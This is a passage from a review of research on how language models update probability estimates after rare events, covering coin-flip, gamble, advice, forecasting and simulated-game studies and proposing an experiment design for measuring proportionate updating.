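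Another of their experiments suggests a fault in the updating too. They showed the models 50 flips from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 from a coin that lands heads 25% of the time. A learner that slightly discounted old flips with each new one fitted the models' predictions better than one that gave every flip equal weight, though discounting is sensible here because the coin changed.

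If a model also discounts old flips of a stable coin, it will overreact to rare outcomes. Suppose each new flip reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 5%, which gives the model a memory of about 20 flips. If the estimated chance of tails is 50%, one more tail raises it only to 52.5%, which is easy to overlook. But if the estimate is 1%, after ten tails in 1,000 flips, one more tail raises it to about 6%, when the full record supports 1.1%. The update ratio is about 19.

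Discounting also makes the order of the flips matter, and order shouldn't matter if the coin is stable. *Everything Is Prediction* (2026), a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, notes that language models' predictions change with the order of the examples in a prompt.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models: Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. They showed the models 100 flips, one at a time, from coins that land heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. After each flip, they asked for a prediction of the next one and compared the model's probability of heads with the one given by Laplace's rule. The estimates usually moved in the right direction, but those from smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while those from larger models often moved too close to 0% or 100%.

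The larger models therefore overreacted to the record as a whole, but this led them to underestimate the probability of the less common side. For example, if a coin lands heads 25% of the time, a model that overreacts to the tails might lower its estimate for heads to 5%.

The wording of the question could also explain some of the extreme answers. The best single prediction for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is heads. A model trained to give the best answer might put nearly all its probability on "heads" even if its internal estimate of the coin's bias is correct. Asking for the percentage of future flips that will land heads would help to show whether the model's estimate is wrong or the model is just choosing the likelier outcome.

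When Samanta and colleagues also put the whole sequence of flips in a single prompt, the smaller models sometimes gave visibly different estimates than when the flips arrived one by one. The evidence was identical, so the format must have caused part of the error. The difference shrank in larger models, but their estimates were still poorly calibrated.

### Reacting to a rare loss or win

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) used an outcome with a 10% chance, which is closer to a rare event than heads on a coin that lands heads 25% of the time. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people, and each participant did a single task of 100 choices between two options. In one task, the safe option paid nothing, while the gamble won 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise. In another, the gamble lost 1 point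 90% of the time and won 10 otherwise. Participants weren't told the odds, but after every choice they saw what both options had paid.

The gamble with the rare loss averages −0.1 points a round, and the gamble with the rare win averages +0.1. Someone who knew the odds and wanted the most points would refuse the first and accept the second. People and models mostly did the opposite, as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was. The table shows how often they gambled. The ranges cover two formats, a running conversation and a prompt that listed every earlier round.

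| Participants | Gamble with a rare loss | Gamble with a rare win |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82–90% | 33–49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74–85% | 14–16% |

These averages hide a strong but very brief reaction. The models rarely gambled immediately after a 10-point loss, but one round later they gambled almost as often as before. A rare win had the opposite effect, which disappeared just as quickly. Across all four tasks in the study, the rule "choose whatever paid more last time" matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and format, compared with 67% of people's.

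People reacted less strongly than the models at first. Among those who had just gambled, 67% gambled again after a 10-point loss, compared with 78% after a 1-point win. A surprise could also make people abandon a choice that had just won them points. After winning 10 points, only 33% took the same gamble again, compared with 52% after losing 1 point. The rare event's influence on people was weakest three rounds later and then grew again. Earlier experiments had found the same wave pattern in people, but the models did not show it.

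The models' immediate reaction isn't necessarily an overreaction, because a small change in the estimated probability can reverse the best choice. The gamble with the rare loss is worth taking only if the chance of losing is below 1 in 11, or 9.1%, which is close to the true 10%. Suppose a player has seen 3 losses in 44 rounds. Under Laplace's rule, the estimated chance of a loss is 8.7%, so the player should gamble. If the next round is another loss, the estimate rises to 10.6% and the player should stop.

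Going back to the gamble one round later is harder to defend, because in this example the estimate would take eight rounds without a loss to return to 1 in 11. The models' clearest mistake was therefore that the loss stopped affecting their choices too soon, even when the prompt listed the whole history.

A model may also process information without using it in its choices. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B repeatedly play simple games against opponents with fixed strategies. They trained a simple statistical model to read an estimate of the opponent's strategy from each language model's internal activity. The best response to that estimate would have earned more than the language model's own choices in about 95% of games. So GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash may have retained some information about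 earlier losses without using it. Both were low-cost models from 2024, and larger or newer models may behave differently.

### Why studies disagree about the direction

Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other. In the favourite-authors experiment described earlier, Imran and colleagues found that every model they tested updated too little, with average update ratios below one half. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's Gemma 3 12B reacted far too strongly to disagreement.

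Kumaran and colleagues asked the model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the two answers. They then gave it advice from another language model and told it how accurate that adviser was. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy. When they hid the model's first answer from it, opposing advice reduced its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required. Agreeing advice raised its confidence by about the right amount (1.095 times what the rule required).

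Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. If its confidence fell 2.58 times as far, to 37%, it would switch. The 2.58 ratio compares changes in probability; in log-odds, the ratio for this example is 2.3.

We can also test for overreaction by looking at when the model switches answers. A Bayesian should switch to the adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its confidence in its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues measured the initial confidence at which Gemma switched half the time. If Gemma's final confidence at that point was about 50%, we can calculate an update ratio from their result.

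| Adviser's accuracy | Bayesian switches below | Gemma usually switched below | Implied update ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% | Undefined |
| 60% | 60% | 92% | 6.0 |
| 70% | 70% | 96% | 3.8 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should have had no effect. The implied ratio was higher for the 60% adviser than for the 70% adviser. People in the card experiment also overreacted most to weak evidence, but underreacted to strong evidence.

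Seeing its first answer raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points without any new evidence. Opposing advice then made it change its answer 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. After subtracting the boost from seeing the answer, opposing advice still had twice the effect it should have had. But the two errors largely cancelled out, so the model underreacted slightly overall and its final confidence was about 9 points too high. With the answer hidden, it had overreacted to the same advice, leaving its confidence 30 points too low.

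The type of evidence may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Imran and colleagues used incidental remarks, so a model had to work out how each one related to the answer. Kumaran and colleagues gave the model a direct contradiction along with a stated accuracy. A model could easily miss part of a remark's relevance and still give too much weight to an explicit correction.

Imran and colleagues tested only models without instruction training, while Gemma answered as a chat assistant. Training a model to be helpful might make it defer to corrections, but neither study compared the same model before and after such training.

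Each study also used its own standard for the correct update. Kumaran and colleagues calculated it from the adviser's stated accuracy, while Imran and colleagues used the probability the model itself gave to the exact words of a remark. Imran and colleagues found that updates fell further short when the remark was less probable, and suggest that this may be related to the general shortfall. Models may underreact to surprising statements, but longer remarks also tend to be less probable, so length could produce the same result.

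Errors in the two measures could push the results further apart. Noise in the measured likelihoods lowers the slope that Imran and colleagues reported. Kumaran and colleagues calculated a separate ratio for every answer, which can become very large when the required change is close to zero. But these large ratios can't explain Gemma's tendency to switch at the wrong confidence level, so its overreaction to opposing advice appears to be real.

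The length of the record can also affect how far a model updates. In their repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues read estimates from the models' internal activity and applied Imran and colleagues' measure to them. Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the right size in the early rounds, then became too small. By round 10, the correlation between actual and required updates had fallen below half its initial value. The opponent's first and latest moves were easier to recover from the model's internal activity than those in between. A rare event in the middle of a long record might therefore have less influence than the same event at either end.

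Larger and more recent models appear to follow Bayes' rule more closely, although the evidence is indirect. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey. The models' stated beliefs about guilt correlated moderately with approximate Bayesian answers for large models and more weakly for small ones. But correlation doesn't measure the size of an update. If a model's log-odds always moved twice as far as they should, the changes would still correlate perfectly with the correct ones.

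### Forecasting the next number

Series of random numbers provide another test with a known answer. In a 2023 experiment with people by Afrouzi and colleagues, each number was the previous one multiplied by a fixed fraction, called the persistence, plus a random shock. If the persistence is 0.2 and the latest number is 50, the best forecast for the next is 10. Someone who acts as if the persistence were 0.6 will forecast 30, which is an overreaction to the latest number.

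In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2025, revised January 2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues gave six language models a forecasting task. Each model saw a chart of 40 past numbers and forecast the next two, then received another number and forecast again, for five rounds. The researchers used 600 series, with persistence ranging from 0 to 1.

When GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted the next number, their forecasts implied a persistence close to the true one. The forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the researchers class as smaller models, implied a persistence that was too high, especially when the true persistence was low. People had made the same mistake. The smaller models may also have had more trouble reading numbers from a chart, which could explain some of the difference.

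The large models did worse when forecasting five steps ahead, and overreacted as people had. Their next-step forecasts also got worse when they were told more about how the series worked, though similar information hadn't affected people's forecasts.

Bini and colleagues also asked models ten questions from psychology experiments on beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. These results are weaker evidence than those from the random series, because the models' training data probably includes discussions of such well-known questions.

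In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) later found overreaction in a newer model, Qwen3-32B, when they gave it similar series as text. They regressed its forecast errors on its forecast revisions, where a negative slope is a sign of overreaction. The slope was negative at every level of persistence, from −0.456 when successive numbers were unrelated to −0.260 when each shock was permanent.

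The question may have encouraged this error, because it asked for the change from the latest number rather than the next number. If successive numbers are unrelated and average zero, the correct forecast after a 50 is a fall of 50. A model that predicts a smaller fall has overreacted to the 50, even though its answer may look cautious.

The slope also doesn't show how large the overreaction was. Suppose successive numbers are unrelated. A forecaster who moves both the one-step and the two-step forecast by a tenth of each new number will have a slope of −0.5. So will a forecaster who moves both by nine-tenths, although that overreaction is nine times as large. The result for Qwen therefore shows the direction of its error more clearly than the size.

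### Training models to make better updates

Changing the prompt has so far helped only a little. Bini and colleagues told models to think like a rational investor, which raised the share of rational answers to belief questions by about 3 percentage points. A similar instruction had almost no effect on Qwen's forecasts. When Gao and colleagues explained the bias and told the model to avoid it, the slope moved from −0.456 to −0.438 for unrelated numbers and from −0.260 to −0.150 for permanent shocks.

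Further training worked much better. Gao and colleagues added a small set of adjustable numbers to Qwen and trained only those, using about 30,000 examples that paired a series with its best forecast. On new series, the slopes were between −0.073 and −0.027, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the new series came from the same six processes as the training data, each with a fixed persistence, so the results don't show whether the model would respond quickly enough if the process changed.

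Gao and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen to forecast monthly share returns. Before training, a return 10 percentage points higher in the latest month raised its forecast by 3.9 points. After training on returns from 2001 to 2011, the same difference lowered the forecast by 1.2 points, because the model had learned that strong returns tended to reverse. The change held when they tested the model on returns from 2016 to 2024. But they used separate training data for this task, so the result doesn't show that learning to forecast random series also improves share forecasts.

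Another approach is to train a model to imitate a Bayesian one. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, language models without specific training often make simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight. In the training task, a model recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds. After each round it learns which flight the user preferred, so it can gradually work out how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

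Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B on this task. The version trained on a Bayesian model's recommendations agreed with that model 84% of the time on new cases. A version trained on the flights users actually preferred agreed 69% of the time, and the original model agreed about a third of the time, no better than chance. One misleading observation, a random choice by the user, didn't significantly reduce the Bayesian-trained version's agreement, but three did.

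Training on Bayesian answers helps because the right answer in hindsight may not have been the best guess at the time. In the first round, nobody can know what the user wants. The Bayesian recommendation is the best guess from the evidence so far, while the user's real preference partly reflects information the model doesn't have.

This advantage should be even greater for rare events. Suppose one failure should raise an estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. A model trained on outcomes would need several thousand similar cases before the data clearly supported the higher figure, while a single training example can give the correct probability directly. But the developer must first choose a suitable prior, and a model trained on answers from a bad prior will learn to make bad revisions.

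Tsvilodub and colleagues also examined how training changed the models internally. The version trained on Bayesian answers had more accurate internal estimates of users' preferences, mostly in its middle layers. Transferring those estimates to the version trained on users' real choices improved its recommendations, but they were still worse than those of the Bayesian-trained version. The Bayesian training had therefore improved both the estimates and how the model used them.

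The evidence that better updating carries over to new tasks is encouraging but limited. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025), which introduced the flight training, concludes that models can learn reasoning skills from examples and apply them in new domains. Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach small models to follow several updating rules, including some that imitate human biases. This reduced the error in the models' stated beliefs by 26.5% when the rules had parameter values that weren't in the training data. Because the models also learned to follow the biased rules more accurately, a developer who wants proportionate updates must still choose the right rule.

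## How do language models judge rare events described in reports and news?

Language models tend to give rare events too high a probability when they forecast from a written report. It is less clear that they overreact to news, because a probability that is too high after an event may have been just as high before it.

Suppose a model puts the chance of a fire at 10% both before and after reading about a recent fire, when the right figures are 1% and 1.1%. Its estimates are about ten times too high, but it has underreacted to the report. An experiment that records only the second estimate can't detect the underreaction.

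### Replaying a simulated city

Nobody knows the true probability of a real event, because it either happens or doesn't. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoided this problem by using simulated worlds. They ran each world up to a chosen moment, wrote a report on its state and history, and then continued it 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a flood happened in 20 of those continuations, they took its true probability to be 2%. They then asked 24 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to make forecasts from the reports.

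One study of rare events used Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, with no player in charge. The researchers paused 15 cities at two points each and asked questions about the next 3 to 10 game years, such as whether there would be a nuclear meltdown or a train crash. They classed an event as rare if it happened in at least one but no more than 5% of the simulated continuations.

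The 940 questions about rare events had an average true probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models tended to overestimate less, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between average forecast and general capability. Even so, answering 5% to every question would have scored better than any of the models.

Lee and colleagues also gave the models 206 true-or-false statements about how the game works. Among models of similar general capability, those that scored better on this test made better forecasts of moderately likely events (a correlation of 0.59). For rare events the correlation was only 0.12, so poor knowledge of the game doesn't seem to explain the overestimates.

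### How the choice of questions affects the result

Some of the overestimation comes from selecting questions by their true probability, which the models couldn't know. Suppose two cities have identical reports, but details missing from the reports make the chance of a flood 1% in one and 9% in the other. If such cities are equally common, the best forecast from the reports is 5% for both. Only the first city's flood counts as rare, so even this forecast would seem to overestimate rare floods fivefold. This selection also gives the constant forecast of 5% an unfair advantage, because that forecast relies on knowing that no true probability in the set is above 5%.

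Results from a second game suggest this effect can be large. In FreeCiv, a strategy game, five computer-controlled civilisations compete for territory. Lee and colleagues paused eight games and compared the models' forecasts with base rates calculated from how often the same kind of event happened in the other seven games.

| FreeCiv questions | Average true probability | Models' average forecast | Average base rate from other games |
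|---|---|---|---|
| Rare events (up to 5%) | 2% | 21% | 17% |
| Events between 5% and 95% | 50% | 31% | 48% |

The base rates are sensible forecasts, but they averaged 17% instead of 2% on the questions selected as rare. The models did only slightly worse, averaging 21%. They weren't inflating every probability, since their forecasts for moderately likely and nearly certain events were too low. For moderately likely events, their forecasts had a correlation of only 0.19 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.47 for the base rates. Forecasts that follow the true probabilities so weakly will look too high on events chosen for being unlikely and too low on events chosen for being likely.

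In the city game, 16 of the 24 models beat the equivalent base rates on rare events, although the models hadn't seen the other cities' records. The worst overestimates in this game are harder to attribute to selection alone.

The number of questions in a prompt also mattered. The main experiment put 50 questions in each prompt. When Lee and colleagues gave eight of the models one question at a time, their forecasts for rare events were too high by an average of 15.1 percentage points, compared with 9.6 points with four questions and 7.2 with 50. Someone who asks a model about a single rare event may therefore get a worse overestimate than the main results suggest. But larger groups of questions aren't a cure. In FreeCiv, forecasts made in groups were also lower for likely events, where they were already too low. (The two FreeCiv runs also differed in date and, for two models, in the service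 that ran them.)

The prompts illustrated the answer format with the probabilities 0.65 and 0.03, and this example may have contributed to the overestimates. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 to 24.5% of the questions it received one at a time, but to only 1.9% of those it received in pairs. It may have copied the example, much as people's estimates of deaths from rare causes stayed close to the first figure they heard. Excluding the 0.65 answers reduced the difference between single and paired questions but didn't eliminate it.

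Lee and colleagues set the models to reason as little as possible wherever they could control this. More reasoning might reduce the overestimates, but they tested this only in a small experiment, which used moderately likely events rather than rare ones.

The city reports listed past disasters, so a model could have overreacted to one of them. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because nobody added or removed a disaster to see how the forecasts changed.

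### Forecasts after one new fact

Another part of the study did measure how models react to new facts. A model first made a forecast about a FreeCiv game, such as whether one civilisation would have more territory than another at turn 150. It then received one true fact about the 30 turns after the report, for example that a civilisation had lost at least three cities, and forecast again. Lee and colleagues calculated the new true probability using only the continuations in which the fact was true. They tested 400 combinations of question and fact.

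When a fact should have changed the probability by more than 5 percentage points, the models' forecasts moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. The size of the change was much less accurate. Averaged across models, forecasts moved by 17 points per fact, while the true probability moved by only 7.

This doesn't mean the models consistently moved more than twice as far as they should. Suppose each of four facts should raise a probability by 5 points, but a model changes it by +20, −10, +20 and −10 points. The average change is correct, at +5 points, but the average size of the changes is 15 points. Similarly, in the FreeCiv results, when the correct change was 10 points larger, the models' change was also about 10 points larger on average (a slope of 1.03), but individual changes varied widely. The comparison also isn't an update ratio, because a model that starts from the wrong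 probability may need to move by a different amount than the true probability does.

Asking the question twice explains little of this variation. In 100 cases, Lee and colleagues told the models that the game had continued but no new information was available. Forecasts then moved by 2.7 points on average, compared with 18.7 points when the same cases came with a fact. GPT-5.5 repeated its forecast exactly 96% of the time, and Kimi K2 did so 2% of the time. But the models could see their earlier answers, so this test probably understates how much their forecasts would vary if they started afresh.

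On average, the new facts didn't make the forecasts more accurate. Results were worst when the fact and the question concerned the same quantity, for example when a model was told that a civilisation had lost three cities and then forecast how many it would have later. After such facts, 23 of the 24 models became less accurate. They may have overreacted to the losses, since a civilisation can found new cities or recapture old ones.

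But a change of the right size can also leave a forecast less accurate than no change would. Suppose the true probability is 50% and a model forecasts 30%. A fact then lowers the true probability to 40%, and the model correctly lowers its forecast by 10 points, to 20%. Its error is still 20 points, but it would have been 10 if the model had ignored the fact.

The models' errors were also much larger than the effect of the facts on the true probabilities. After learning a fact, the models' forecasts were typically wrong by about 35 points. A forecaster who knew the original true probability and ignored the fact would typically have been wrong by about 12 points. For most of these questions, improving the starting estimate would have helped more than improving the response to the fact.

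Lee and colleagues used only facts that were true in at least 100 of the 1,000 continuations, so none of the facts was a rare event. The results don't show how a model responds to an event to which it had assigned a very low probability.

### Forecasts after real news

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduced EvolveCast, a test that uses real news. The test paired 1,613 news items with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, made one forecast as of the question's date and another as of the news item's date, this time with access to the news item. The researchers compared each change in a model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast over the same period.

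They conclude that the models moved much less than the community. However, their main measures of the difference in size use squared errors, which don't show whether a model moved too far or not far enough.

The models also did poorly at matching the direction of the community's changes, which the researchers classified as up, down or unchanged. When the models stated a probability before and after the news, their changes matched the community's in 22% to 35% of cases. Random guessing would match in a third. The method may have lowered these scores, because models had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, while any change in the community's forecast counted as a movement, however small. If the community moved from 2% to 1.9%, a model that stayed at 1 on the scale was marked wrong. The scale is particularly unsuitable for rare events because it can't distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000.

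Yuan and colleagues asked models directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The best model's answer matched the direction of the community's forecast 49% of the time. The two larger models tested this way tended to answer "still", meaning no change. The smallest often answered "up" when the community's forecast had fallen or stayed the same.

All the models had trouble recognising news that left the community's forecast unchanged. The larger models did worse at this when they saw the full sequence of news items instead of only the latest one. One model with 7 billion parameters wrongly answered "up" in 278 such cases with the full sequence, compared with 221 with only the latest item. It may have treated each additional story as more evidence for the event, which is a mistake if the stories repeat each other or have no bearing on the question.

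But the news may have been informative even if the community forecast didn't change, because forecasters may have already known about it when they made their earlier forecast. If it was new to the model, some change in the model's forecast would have been reasonable.

The comparison also makes a model look less responsive than it is, because the community's change reflects everything people learned after the question opened, while the model usually saw a single item. If five stories together raised the community's forecast from 10% to 30%, a model that read only one of them should have changed its forecast less. This can't explain all of the difference, because showing the models the full sequence didn't bring their changes closer to the community's. The community might also overreact, as individual volunteers did in the geopolitical forecasts that Augenblick and Rabin studied.

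Much larger models have since become available, so these results are weak evidence about the systems people use in 2026.

### Forecasting epidemics

More capable models overestimated rare events less in the city game, but they did worse than weaker models on some forecasts of rapid growth. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested up to 29 models on series whose growth accelerates, then stops or reverses. The models usually saw only the numbers from the growth phase, without being told what the numbers measured. For each future date, they forecast percentiles from the 10th to the 90th. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the outcome should be above the 90th percentile 10% of the time.

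In one test, language models saw 12 weeks of measles cases from a US state and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. The test covered 1,339 outbreaks between 1928 and 1962. More capable models made better forecasts at two weeks ahead (a correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy) but worse ones at 20 weeks (−0.41). The researchers found a similar reversal with COVID-19 cases, US house prices before the 2000s crash and prices during hyperinflation, but not with influenza.

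They used simulated series to find the cause. More capable models did worse (−0.62) when an epidemic grew exponentially and then an intervention reduced transmission, but better (0.61) when growth was steady before a similar drop.

The difference came mainly from the 90th percentile, which more capable models set higher. For measles, their 90th percentiles were usually still too low, even though setting them higher looks like overreaction to the recent growth. On average, only 21% of outcomes 16 weeks ahead were below the 90th percentile, when 90% should have been, though more capable models came closer to the correct share. Lee and colleagues later found the same problem in these measles forecasts and in FreeCiv.

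More capable models could be better calibrated and still score worse, because the score depends on how far each forecast is from the outcome. A few large overestimates can outweigh many small improvements. These overestimates must have been very large, since the scoring rule for a 90th percentile penalises an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size. Merrill and colleagues attribute the poor scores to ordinary outbreaks that stayed small. But if only about a fifth of the outcomes were below the 90th percentile, a minority of the forecasts must have caused most of the penalty.

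The study's most extreme example is hyperinflation in Brazil. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but its central forecast was about seven million times too high. When asked directly about historical hyperinflations, models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 tests, but naming the country and period didn't improve the pattern in their forecasts. Context helped more with measles, where telling models that the numbers described a communicable disease weakened the link between capability and poor 20-week forecasts from −0.50 to −0.08.

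Training may also contribute. In a comparison of four versions of Llama 3.1, the larger models and those trained to follow instructions made worse long-range forecasts of simulated epidemics.

These experiments test how models extend a trend, not how they react to one event. The surprising event, the end of the growth, came after the models had made their forecasts. A model that expected growth to continue gave too little weight to a possible change. The researchers also chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth had ended, so even a forecaster who gave the right weight to continued growth would seem to forecast too high. They excluded very small measles outbreaks but did not otherwise select outbreaks by severity.

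### Recent examples and vivid details

The availability heuristic suggests a more direct test, which is to ask a model how likely something is with and without a recent example in the prompt. None of the studies above did this. A higher estimate with the example wouldn't by itself show a bias, because the example might be legitimate evidence.

Suppose a model is asked how likely a dam is to fail this year, and a longer version of the prompt adds that a similar dam failed last month. How much this should raise the estimate depends on how many observed failures the model's prior is equivalent to. If the prior already includes this failure, or if the researcher picked it from a long record because it was a failure, the estimate should barely change.

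The choice to mention an example may also be informative. A person who asks about a dam and brings up another dam's failure probably thinks the two are related. A model could reasonably assume that the dams share a design or a builder, even if the person doesn't say so.

Testing the effect of vividness avoids most of these difficulties. Two prompts could report the same failure, one in a plain sentence and the other with vivid details that add no evidence. The model should give the same estimate for both, whatever its prior. Albertazzi and colleagues tested how people respond to such details, but there seems to be no published test of this kind on a current language model.

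The closest evidence comes from FreeCiv. In 36 of the 400 cases, the new fact concerned civilisations that the question wasn't about. The forecasts became slightly more accurate on average, so the models changed their answers even though the fact should have given them very little information. All the facts were single plain sentences, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more dramatic account would have moved the forecasts further.

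## How should an experiment on proportionate updating be built?

An experiment on proportionate updating has to measure how unsure a system was before an event, because that determines how far its estimate should move. The language-model studies described so far didn't do this for a rare event. The experimenter can ask the system for its range of plausible base rates and use that range to calculate how far one event should move the estimate. The experimenter then tells the system that one event has occurred, asks for a new estimate, and calculates the update ratio.

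### Asking for a range

A probability estimate alone doesn't determine how far one event should move it. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two beta distributions with a mean of 60%, one worth 50 observations and the other worth five. One more occurrence of the event should raise the first mean to 60.8% and the second to 66.7%.

Asking how confident the system is doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to turn words into numbers. In an example from *LLM-Prior* (2025), a language model turned "quite confident" into a prior with as much weight as 10 coin flips, and "very certain" into one with as much weight as 20. Other numbers would be just as defensible.

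Asking for percentiles is better. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of quantities such as average salaries. The prompt specified that the range should express uncertainty about the average, not variation between individuals. A test of base rates needs a similar instruction to distinguish uncertainty about a machine's failure rate, which may span a factor of ten, from whether the machine fails on a given day.

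### A worked item

Suppose the first prompt describes a new type of water pump. Every pump of this type has the same fixed but unknown daily chance of failing. The system gives 1 in 5,600 as the 5th percentile of that chance, 1 in 1,400 as the median and 1 in 350 as the 95th percentile. It gives 1 in 1,000 as the chance that a randomly chosen pump fails tomorrow.

Each percentile is four times the one before, so a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 4 fits them exactly. Its σ is ln(4)/1.645, or 0.843, and its mean is 1 in 982. This is close to the stated 1 in 1,000, so the answers are consistent. By the m + v/m result, one failure in one trial should multiply the estimate by exp(σ²), or 2.03, which raises the log-odds by 0.71.

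The second prompt adds that engineers picked one pump at random yesterday morning, watched it all day, and saw it fail. The random choice matters because the failure would be much weaker evidence if someone had mentioned the pump only because it failed.

| New estimate | Change in log-odds | Update ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 900 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.31 | 3.25 |
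| 1 in 20 | 3.96 | 5.57 |

This item doesn't require the system to judge the strength of the evidence separately, because the probability of seeing the failure is the failure rate itself. Other tests do, such as *BASIL* (2025), which studies whether language models defer too much to users and calculates the correct posterior from a prior and two likelihoods. But *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that asking a model directly for a log-likelihood ratio gave inflated values, often with the wrong sign.

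The researcher should give each prompt to a fresh copy of a language model, or to a different random group of people. Otherwise the first answer may influence the second, as it did when Gemma could see its earlier choice. The prompts should also avoid sample probabilities, which a model might copy.

### Controls

The worked item can show that a system moved too far, but not why. The controls below change one feature at a time.

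| Control | What the second prompt contains | Required change |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid account | The same failure, with smoke, alarms and a frightened worker | Estimate doubles |
| Repeated reports | Ten reports of the same failure | Estimate doubles |
| Statistic | "Pumps watched: 1. Failures: 1." | Estimate doubles |
| Event already counted | A description of a failure that was in the original record | None |
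| Irrelevant event | A fire at a bakery abroad | None |
| Large jump | A failure that probably reveals a defect | Estimate rises 83-fold |

The vivid details must be equally likely whatever the failure rate is. The plain version should contain the same amount of dull detail, so that length doesn't explain the result. Another version should report no news, to show whether estimates drift towards 50% by themselves. Albertazzi and colleagues found this drift in the theft experiment, along with overreaction to informative clues.

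When an event should not change the estimate, the researcher should compare any change that follows it with the change when the question is asked again without news. A dull, irrelevant event is also a useful comparison, because irrelevant information may itself affect the answer. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence lowered language models' confidence in their answers under most of the measures it used.

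The repeated reports should come in both identical and reworded versions. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Gemini Pro accepted claims 76% of the time after three identical reports and 100% of the time after three differently worded ones. A researcher should also ask the model how many failures the reports describe, since it may correctly answer one and still overcount the evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) separately tests whether models recognize medical papers from the same clinical trial and whether they avoid overcounting them.

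A system could pass the repetition control by ignoring everything after the first report. Another item should therefore describe the failure of a second pump, also chosen at random in advance. The estimate should then double again, to about 1 in 240.

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources, with each report right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three reports if their errors were independent, but only one if they were copies. When told to count each source only once, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744 cases with independent errors, which moved their probabilities further from the correct ones.

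If the story and the statistic move the estimate by different amounts, the cause may be the format rather than the drama. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 16 new coin flips moved several models' estimates about twice as far when stated as a count as when written out. A story about an equally rare but boring event, such as a pump displaying the wrong date, would help separate the two explanations.

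For the large jump, suppose 99% of pumps fail on 1 day in 10,000, while 1% have a defect and fail on 1 day in 10. A randomly chosen pump has a 1 in 910 chance of failing on a given day. If it fails, there is a 91% chance that it has the defect, and its chance of failing again the next day, after a restart, rises to 1 in 11. A system that answers 1 in 100 after every failure has an update ratio of 3.25 on the original item but only 0.49 on this one. The researcher should report the two ratios separately, because Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

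### Can the system's stated range be trusted?

Language models often give ranges that are too narrow. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 95% intervals around statistics such as disease rates. The intervals contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, and more reasoning didn't consistently help. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found that 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time.

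A range that is too narrow makes the required revision too small, so a sensible answer can look like an overreaction. In the pump example, a wider range with the same mean and an error factor of 10 would require a sevenfold rise. The answer of 1 in 100 would then have an update ratio of 1.2 instead of 3.25.

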